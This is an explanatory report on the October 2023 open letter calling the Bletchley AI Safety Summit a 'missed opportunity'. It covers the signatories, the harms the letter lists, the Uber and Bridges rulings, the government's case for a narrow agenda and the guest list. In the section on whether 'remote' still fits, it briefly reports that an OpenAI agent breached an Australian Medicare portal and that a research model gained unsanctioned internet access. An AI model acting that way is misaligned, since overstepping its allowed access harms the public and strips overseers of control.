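# The October 2023 open letter calling the Bletchley AI summit a "missed opportunity"

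## What the letter said and who signed it

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, about the AI Safety Summit his government was about to hold at Bletchley Park. They called the summit "a missed opportunity". They argued that the government had marginalised the people most affected by AI and focused too much of the agenda on remote dangers rather than the harm AI was already causing.

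### Background to the summit

The idea of a summit took hold in the spring of 2023, when prominent AI researchers and executives were warning that AI could lead to human extinction. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories, who included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three chief executives also met Sunak that month and, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI.

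Sunak announced an AI summit on 7 June. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the experts' warning of the week before. It quotes only Sunak and five technology executives. In August, the government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* gave the dates, 1 and 2 November, and the venue, a wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire.

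The summit was about "frontier AI", by which the government meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. In their introduction to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials set out two dangers: misuse, such as using a model for a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and domestic policy. They wanted governments and companies to agree on what the risks were, what developers should do about them and how to keep working together afterwards. They limited attendance to around 100 people to keep the discussion "small and focused".

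### The text of the letter

The letter is about 300 words long, and the TUC (the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions) printed it in full under its press release. The signatories begin by reminding Sunak that AI "will fundamentally alter the way we live, work ...". They are quoting the opening sentence of the government's own introduction, though the subject there is a "technological revolution" and not AI alone. They then object that the summit has marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. This complaint about attendance comes before the complaint about the agenda, and it rests on the government's own premise. If AI is going to change how everybody works, then working people have a stake in it and ought to have a place at a meeting about it.

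The signatories then write that the involvement of civil society (charities, campaign groups, trade unions and other organisations outside government and business) "has been selective and limited". They could not accurately have said there was none. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had hosted a roundtable with civil-society groups at the end of the summer, as the UK government reported on 4 September. Her department had also partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK on four preparatory events. The director of one signatory, an American research group called the AI Now Institute, also took part on both days of the summit, according to the institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023).

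The letter then states, "This is a missed opportunity." The wording is close, perhaps by accident, to that of the government's introduction, which said that turning away from action on AI safety would be "a monumental missed opportunity for mankind".

The letter's longest sentence makes the remaining criticisms of the summit. It calls the event "closed door" and "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks, that is, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It also says the companies that build frontier AI "now seek to shape the rules" for it. The letter puts both "existential risks" and "frontier" in quotation marks, which distances it from the government's terms. Its description is also somewhat narrower than the summit's agenda, which covered misuse such as a criminal using a model for a cyber attack, even one far too small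 to threaten humanity.

The coordinators used stronger language in publicity for the letter than in the letter itself. The charge that Big Tech "dominated" the summit appears in the headline of Connected by Data's press release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, but not in the letter. The phrases "tech bros" and "apocalyptic risks" come from quotations given for the release by Kate Bell of the TUC and Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, respectively.

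The signatories contrast remote risks with the harm that AI systems already in use are doing. The letter lists people being fired by an algorithm, loan applicants being profiled unfairly by identity or postcode, and people living under "authoritarian biometric surveillance" and "discredited predictive policing", the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The last harm it lists is that small businesses and artists lose out while "a handful of big tech companies" gain more power. This is a problem of market structure, whereas the others concern what a system does to a particular person. The letter gives no cases or figures for any of these harms, which is normal for a one-page open letter but means readers have to take the list on trust.

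The signatories write that dealing with the harms on their list "will lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they accept that future risks will need managing and do not dismiss existential risk. They do not explain how dealing with present harms would help later. Presumably they thought that regulators, duties of disclosure and routes to redress would still be there when stronger systems arrived. These could plausibly help with some dangers, but much less plausibly with others. For example, a right to challenge an automated sacking does little about a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

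The signatories make their request only near the end of the letter. They say that people with "a wide range of expertise" and the communities most exposed to AI's harms "must have a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in "the work that has to follow". They want this inclusion to widen the agenda. They do not ask Sunak to cancel or postpone the summit, and they do not specify a law, a regulator or a number of seats. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was far more specific. It called, as Ritchie and colleagues note, for a six-month pause on training runs larger than the one behind GPT-4.

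The demand was vague enough that a shop workers' union, a privacy campaign and a professor of machine learning could all sign it. It also gave the government nothing definite to concede or refuse. Half of the demand could not be met, because two days before the summit it was too late to change the guest list. Cantwell-Corn, the senior campaigns and policy officer at Connected by Data, was already thinking beyond the summit when he said that AI policy-making "needs a re-think", in Britain and abroad.

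### The three coordinators

The TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The TUC brings together 48 unions with 5.5 million members and campaigns on pay, conditions and rights at work. Bell complained that AI already influences who gets or loses a job, while working people have no say. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have "a powerful say" over data and AI, and the letter's demand uses the same phrase. Open Rights Group defends digital rights such as privacy and free expression through public campaigns, legal action and policy work. Burke was particularly concerned that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

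This division of labour probably helps explain the mix of harms in the letter. Dismissal by algorithm is a trade-union issue and surveillance is a digital-rights issue, while the language about voices and seats is closest to Connected by Data's own.

### The signatories

The coordinators described the signatories in two ways in their release. At the top, they wrote that "more than 100 UK and international organisations, experts and campaigners" had signed the letter, a count that includes individuals. In the first full sentence below, they wrote that "more than 100 civil society organisations" had signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* repeats the claim about organisations, as does the announcement by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, its own version of the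 release, omits that sentence and has "over 100 signatories" instead. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) and *Annual Report 2023–24* also count signatories. The safe figure is therefore more than 100 signatories, counting organisations and individuals together. More than 100 organisations may have signed, but the coordinators' later wording does not support that.

Unions gave the letter most of its weight in numbers. Computer Weekly, which published an unusually full list of names, reported the size of the big confederations:

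- The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, represents 60 unions and 12.5 million workers.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents 45 million members in 41 countries.
- The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories.

Adding these figures together would count some members twice, because national federations such as the TUC and the AFL-CIO belong to the ITUC. A confederation's officers also decide whether to sign, without a vote of its members. UNI Global Union and IndustriALL, a federation of industrial unions, each signed along with their European arms. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful", but she thought AI could improve many people's work if they had the right protections and a share in the gains.

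The British unions that signed separately included Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists, the transport union TSSA, United Tech and Allied Workers, and the National Education Union. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists another teachers' union, NASUWT, among the signatories.

The shop workers' union Usdaw, which has more than 350,000 members, gave its reasons for signing in *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023). Paddy Lillis, its general secretary, pointed to the pandemic, when ministers, employers and unions had devised the furlough scheme together and Usdaw had helped to agree the safety measures under which shops reopened. Lillis took this as proof that consultation worked, and complained that the government had forgotten the lesson. He also went well beyond the letter, which took no position on legislation. Usdaw wanted a legal framework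 to protect workers' rights, with a voice for staff when an employer brings in new technology and specific safeguards against discrimination. It also wanted retraining, and cited an estimate that nine in ten British employees would need it by 2030.

The human rights organisations that signed included Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International, Access Now and Big Brother Watch. Consumers International and the children's rights group 5Rights also signed. The week before the summit, Sunak had presented AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters as progress. In Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, Damini Satija, who ran Amnesty's work on algorithmic accountability, objected that he had ignored research on how such systems discriminate.

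Technology organisations signed too, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the AI Now Institute, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), which Tim Berners-Lee founded. The ODI's *A week in data and AI* confirms that it signed. Two of the best-known individual signatories had recently held advisory posts close to the government. Tabitha Goldstaub was a former chair of the AI Council, an expert committee that had advised ministers on AI strategy. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until the government disbanded the board that September. Their signatures make it harder to attribute the letter to campaigners who did not understand the technology. The TUC and Open Rights Group also mention unnamed members of the House of Lords, but Connected by Data's version of the release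 does not.

The coordinators listed "individuals associated to" the AI Council, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Computing Society. The British Safety Council incorrectly reported that the AI Council and the Turing Institute themselves had signed. The Turing is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and had run one of the government's official preparatory events on 11 October, so its signature would have meant a summit partner publicly condemning the event. The AI Council could not have signed because, by the British Safety Council's own description, it was a former committee.

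At least one signatory, Gary Marcus, added his name late because he had lost the letter in his email. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of the AI company Geometric Intelligence, did so after governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement they issued on the summit's opening day. He called the letter "perhaps historic" and gave his reason: "we can't let big tech call all the shots."

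## Which harms the summit should have discussed

The signatories cited no cases of the harms they listed, though court rulings were available. By October 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam had ruled against Uber over dismissals by software, and the Court of Appeal in London had ruled against a Welsh police force over its use of facial recognition.

### Dismissal by algorithm

Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers sued under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that two employees on its risk team made the final decision. The team was based in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

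The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber could not explain what its employees had contributed to three of the four decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had let those drivers give their side. They held that software alone had dismissed the three drivers, which was unlawful. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so that driver lost on this point. The judges also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to withhold information about the automated decisions. WageIndicator's summary concludes that there was meaningful human involvement in every case, which contradicts both the law firm's account and its own description of the judges' reasoning. Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost a similar case, as Lomas reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data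 rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023).

Uber then failed to comply. On 5 October, less than four weeks before the letter, a district court found that Uber had still not explained the automated part of its decisions to two of the drivers, one of them from the UK. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. ADCU, the drivers' own union, reports these details in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, but Eurofound, an EU agency, records the same sums in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the case, signed the letter.

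Four drivers' cases don't show how common such dismissals are, but they do show that "fired from your job by algorithm" described something that had happened to a British worker, among others. The government could reply that the drivers won under an existing law, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU. However, six months after the ruling, two of them still had no explanation. James Farrar, the union's general secretary, complained that British ministers were "dismantling" these protections through a data bill then before Parliament.

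### Facial recognition and benefit checks

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people the police were not looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He took the force to court with the support of Liberty, which later signed the letter.

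Bridges won on three of his five grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). The judges found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist. They also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But they called the effect on Bridges minor and the use of the system proportionate, and noted that there was no clear evidence of actual bias.

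This ruling supports a weaker claim than the letter's. The police had used a powerful tool without proper rules or checks, which is a good reason for a government to act, but the judges' findings do not support the campaigners' word "authoritarian". The case was also not about predictive policing, so the letter needs other evidence for calling that practice "discredited".

Damini Satija of Amnesty International raised a harm that the letter does not name. She said that the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations in an earlier experiment with such technology. She also cited the Dutch tax authorities' system for detecting fraudulent child benefit claims, which Amnesty found to be discriminatory in 2021. Her examples matter because the state was the user, so ministers did not need an international agreement or any technology company's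 consent to change how a British department checks benefit claims.

Mary Towers, an employment rights officer at the TUC, told Sky News (in a story reposted by Newsio) that the union had no objection to work on "hypothetical future risks" so long as it did not come "at the expense of dealing with existing harms". Her complaint is easier to defend than the letter's because it can be right even if the future risks are serious, but it does depend on work on those risks taking away from work on existing harms.

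### The government's case for a narrow agenda

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, four days before the letter, Sunak argued that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. He said that they were competing to build the best models quickly and did not always understand what those models might become capable of. He argued that they should not be left "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

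Sunak was more restrained about extinction than the letter might suggest. He described dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He put loss of human control last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and said that some experts thought it would never happen. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now, but that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious.

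Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained its timing to MPs a week afterwards. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. Neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but the company had no serious competitor then. Clifford doubted that a company under commercial pressure would wait as long.

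Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, made probably the best argument for the narrow agenda. Britain already had regulators for data protection, medicines and competition, which could use their existing powers against harms in their fields. "The gap has been on the safety side," he said. On this view, the summit was meant to deal with a problem nobody else was dealing with, whereas an unfairly sacked driver could already go to a regulator or a court. The systems in the Uber and Bridges cases were also not frontier AI. Uber's applied dozens of fraud rules and the one in Bridges matched faces, and a meeting about the successors to GPT-4 would not obviously have improved either.

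Clifford also hinted at a diplomatic reason. He told the MPs that countries disagreed widely about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues. A first meeting that included both the United States and China was more likely to agree on a short list of dangers than a long one.

The argument is weaker on domestic regulation. Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". That is a fair question about frontier models, but a poor reason to delay rules on dismissal software or police cameras, which judges had by then examined in detail. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed Mian on the government's voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. Clark said it had produced six reports in more than a year. Mian accepted that there was more to do, but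 said the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers and so saw no need for an AI bill.

### What was on the agenda

The UK government had published the programme two weeks before the letter. The first day had eight roundtables, four about risks and four about what developers, governments and scientists should do. Three of the risk roundtables dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, respectively. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts while ministers held their own session.

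Present harms therefore had a small place at the summit. Clifford objected to reports that the organisers had excluded bias. He told the committee that researchers had opened that roundtable with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class. This was a present harm in a frontier model, and it fit the summit much better than the Uber case would have. Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

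The government published the conclusions of each roundtable on 1 November. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on societal risks, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This was close to the signatories' view of what deserved alarm. The group wanted governments to make better use of existing laws and to bring a wide cross-section of citizens onto their advisory boards. The scientists' group warned about the concentration of power, another of the letter's themes.

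One of the summit's eight roundtables dealt with present harms, so the summit did not ignore them altogether, though the letter did not quite claim that it had. The programme is little evidence against the letter's actual charge, that the summit was "overly focused" elsewhere. People can reasonably disagree about whether one roundtable in eight was too few. But none of the eight summaries mentions dismissal, the management of workers or police use of AI, so the harms that mattered most to the unions were missing even from the roundtable on present harms.

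### Whether distant risks displace present harms

Many critics of the summit assumed that attention to distant risks takes something away from present harms. What it takes away could be public concern, money or politicians' time, and the evidence is different for each.

The best evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with opening text about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the second and third studies, how likely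 various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If distant risks crowd out present ones in people's minds, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

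| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
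| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. That is reassuring, though less so for a British debate, because the third study recruited only Americans, while half of the second study's 3,000 participants were in the UK. All groups in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

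These experiments cannot settle the argument about Bletchley. Survey respondents can give every danger a high score, but the organisers of a two-day meeting had a fixed number of hours, so time spent on loss of control left less for dismissal. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how members of the public answered a survey after reading a few headlines, not how ministers and officials behave after months of warnings from experts and companies. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas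 can make documented harms less visible.

There was certainly a trade-off in political time within the summit, but it is much less clear that there was one across the government as a whole. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the distraction argument premise by premise, including whether talk of existential risk really caused each supposed effect. The same question is useful here. Sunak called his reluctance to regulate "a point of principle" about innovation, and Mian said that regulators already had the powers they needed. Either reason would have kept an employment bill off the timetable even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

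The American government also did both at once. In the week of the summit, the White House issued an executive order on AI that, in Clifford's words, went "way beyond safety". Clark read the committee a list from a draft memorandum to federal agencies that accompanied the order, covering uses of AI such as matching faces, predicting offending and screening tenants. Britain could presumably have done something similar that week. That makes the British government's record on present harms harder to excuse, but it also suggests that the summit was not the reason for it.

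The known funding is £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Mian said that this covered the current financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade. This was a large sum for a new body, but to show that it displaced other work, a critic would have to find a regulator or programme that lost money because of it. Sunak had also promised that the institute would examine "social harms like bias and misinformation", so some of the money was meant for present harms.

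### British rules since the summit

The data bill that Farrar attacked lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The letter had made no definite demand, but in April 2024 the TUC published a model bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It would have required employers to consult unions about high-risk uses of AI and given workers a right to have a human review decisions made about them.

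Parliament loosened the rules on dismissal by algorithm, moving the law away from what the unions wanted. The old Article 22 let a company make a serious decision about someone by software alone only in a few circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a similar restriction for sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or union membership, but otherwise generally permits automated decisions if the company tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act also counts a decision as automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in it, the point on which Uber lost. A British driver in the same position today could probably still win because Uber gave no hearing, but could not usually object to the use of software itself.

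In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost a legal challenge to the policy the force had adopted that September. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy confined the cameras to three kinds of use and set criteria for watchlists, which had been missing in the Bridges case. The judges ruled only on the general policy, not on the facts of Thompson's stop (Tech Policy Press, *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*). Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026) reported that an appeal was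 planned.

Ministers have since decided that police policy is not enough, and on 4 November 2026 they promised new laws on facial recognition and an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The promise came six years after Bridges won his appeal and three years after the letter. That delay fits the signatories' complaint that present harms were not getting enough attention, though the court rulings are consistent with the government's answer that existing law could restrain those harms.

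### Whether "remote" still fits

At the summit, participants in the roundtable on loss of control agreed that current systems were fairly easy to control. The systems needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve on all of this. They concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule one out for later models.

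The improvement came within three years. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

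Neither incident came near to threatening humanity, and the letter called only existential risks "remote", so the word may still be defensible in that narrow sense. But the summit's agenda went beyond extinction, and its roundtable on loss of control met to discuss systems acting outside their limits. For that danger, "remote" was a bad forecast, and Clifford's view that "all these things" should count as short-term has proved much more accurate.

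The Medicare breach also fits poorly into the division between present and future harms that both sides used in 2023, because it was both a loss-of-control incident at a frontier company and an intrusion into a public service that ordinary people depend on. The Australian government did not find out for three months, which supports the case for a legal duty to disclose. The drivers had gone to court to enforce this kind of rule against Uber.

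## Who should have been in the room

The signatories told Sunak that including the people most exposed to AI's harms would give ministers "the full picture". The organisers thought a small meeting on a narrow subject was more likely to achieve something.

### The case for a wider guest list

People affected by a computer system often notice faults that its makers miss. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies point to the Post Office scandal. People running British post offices reported errors in Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software, but the Post Office did not believe them and prosecuted hundreds. Horizon was not AI, but the drivers Uber dismissed by software were in a similar position. Mary Towers of the TUC gave more examples at a fringe event the day before the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. She described software that judges staff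 without considering the context and pushes the pace of work to unsustainable levels.

This argument is strong for software that manages people but weak for some of the summit's other subjects. A warehouse worker knows how a productivity tracker affects a shift, but has no special insight into whether a language model could help somebody make a pathogen. For dangers like that, the case for inclusion has to rest on legitimacy, since everyone would bear the consequences and so should have some say. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, came close to this view after chairing a roundtable at the summit. "This needs to be everybody's conversation," she said, as Computer Weekly reported, and she wanted decision-makers to hear the public and "not just consult" them.

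The signatories also objected to companies shaping the rules that would bind them. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, had told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". That risk is a good reason to invite people who can challenge what companies say about their products, but independent scientists and regulators could do this too, often with more technical knowledge than trade unionists. Unions have a better claim to a seat because their members have something at stake.

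### The case for a small meeting

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, announced on X that there would be about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company chief executives, academics and international civil society. Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations", he said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. The companies would be those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this would let them "pull up the drawbridge", saying the purpose was to put them under more scrutiny than smaller firms. Like the unions, Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, was disappointed, and she complained to Tech Monitor about the exclusion of start-ups.

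The meeting did produce agreements. The main ones, as Clifford described them to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, were:

- **The Bletchley Declaration.** All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a statement on what frontier AI is, what risks it poses and how they might work together on them. The European Union signed too.
- **A "State of the Science" report.** Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, would lead it, with experts nominated by the 28 governments.
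- **Testing before release.** Nine developers agreed with a smaller group of governments that states could test their next models for extreme risks.
- **Further summits.** South Korea and France would host the next two.

None of this was binding. Clifford told the MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Even so, Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the package to be at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier, though limited in focus. Ciaran Martin, a professor of practice at Oxford, thought critics were comparing the summit with an event that could never have happened. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), he said that "the alternative was not a better event" but nothing at all.

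A workshop run by Connected by Data on 31 October gives the summit's organisers some unintended support. Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* describes how participants had 45 minutes to design their own summit. The starting list included bias, the impact on work and existential risk, but they voted instead for people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. These subjects are important, but the American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to sign a joint statement on democracy.

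But the organisers' argument works much better against a wider agenda than against a wider guest list. Governments negotiated the declaration among themselves and announced it on the opening day, so a union official at one of that day's roundtables could hardly have delayed it. The testing agreement involved national security and commercial secrets, which is a better reason to limit attendance. However, the organisers had drawn up a separate invitation list for that session on the second day, and Clifford described the first day as "broad and inclusive".

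Lack of space does not convincingly explain the TUC's absence either. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 representatives attended, about 50% more than Clifford had planned for. The summit had room for Sony, the business software company Salesforce and the German defence start-up Helsing, none of them an obvious builder of the most powerful models, so it could have made room for the TUC.

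### The 24 events beforehand

The UK government acknowledged that attendance was limited and pointed to its wider consultation. By its own count, there were 24 events before the summit, and ministers attended most of them. It named six partners, none of them a trade union: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. Officials also held roundtables for chief executives, venture capitalists and think tanks. Trade unionists may have attended some of the events, but the government's summary mentions only people from "media, business, charity, and research sectors".

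People at these events raised several of the letter's concerns, including lost jobs, discrimination and the danger of large companies capturing the regulators. Officials recorded these concerns without trying to establish how many participants shared them. They said the views had "helped shape the conversation" but did not identify any resulting change to the summit's programme.

Members of both Houses of Parliament had asked about the summit before the letter appeared. In July, Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked how the department had consulted civil society about it. The answer, reproduced in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described an event for "key countries, as well as leading technology companies and researchers". Parallel Parliament records that in October Baroness O'Grady, a former general secretary of the TUC, asked whether the summit would address risks to workers,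 including in hiring, firing and surveillance.

The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. The nearest thing to a reply came on 8 November, when Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, told Emran Mian that some organisations had felt left out. Mian said that some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone". He thought people had "massively oversold" the division between civil-society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction, and that the guest list showed this. His answer addressed the range of opinion at the summit, but not the signatories' complaint that workers and affected communities were absent. He also gave no criteria for the invitations, which he called a "judgment" about who should be part of the conversation.

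### Was it closed, dominated by Big Tech and marginalising?

The UK government published the guest list on 31 October, the day after the letter, so the signatories wrote the letter without seeing it. The list has 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 from industry and related fields, 27 governments besides the UK's, and seven multilateral organisations such as the United Nations. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla (through its foundation) and the AI Now Institute, are on it.

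The summit was "closed" in that nobody could attend without an invitation and the organisers kept reporters out of the roundtables. The word is less accurate about information, because the chairs reported back on a livestream and the government published written summaries the same day. The government was slower to say who had attended, since its list named organisations rather than people. When Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for names in January 2024, the government replied that it would publish a more detailed list "in due course" and was checking that this complied with data protection law.

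The charge in the coordinators' publicity that Big Tech "dominated" the summit is numerically wrong. Industry accounted for 40 of the 120 bodies on the list. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, and only 18 of those as large, established firms. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

However, these counts do not measure influence. Each organisation counts once, whether it is a university or Microsoft, and the list does not show who set the agenda, who spoke or whose consent the hosts needed. The categories are also loose. Of the 46 academic and civil-society bodies, at least 17 are universities or parts of them, with Oxford appearing three times, and a small minority are campaign groups. The category also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body that Clifford chaired,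 and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that is also on the industry list.

The companies had privileged access to the summit, but "dominated" is too strong a word for their role. The best evidence of their special influence comes from the second day, when nine developers joined a select group of governments to settle the terms of testing. The outcome needed the developers' agreement because no law compelled them. The chief executives of three AI companies had also encouraged Sunak to hold a summit. But the companies accepted more government scrutiny than they had faced before. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared their safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework" and said that many people in the room had told them it was not good enough. Sunak himself objected to early regulation, so the voluntary outcome does not prove that the companies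 got their way.

"Marginalised" is the best supported of the three charges, at least for workers. The list included no trade unions. A month later, in *Tech workers say*, Buckley was still asking on behalf of the tech workers' union UTAW why the government had not invited any. Other affected communities were somewhat better represented, through groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems. Van Huffelen thought this was not enough and wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

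### The attendees' statement

Some of the summit's civil-society guests made much the same case. In a statement issued during the event, seven organisations and five individuals called on governments to regulate the harms that existing AI systems were causing. The AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing* lists the signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on risks to society. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, which supports Mian's point that the two camps overlapped.

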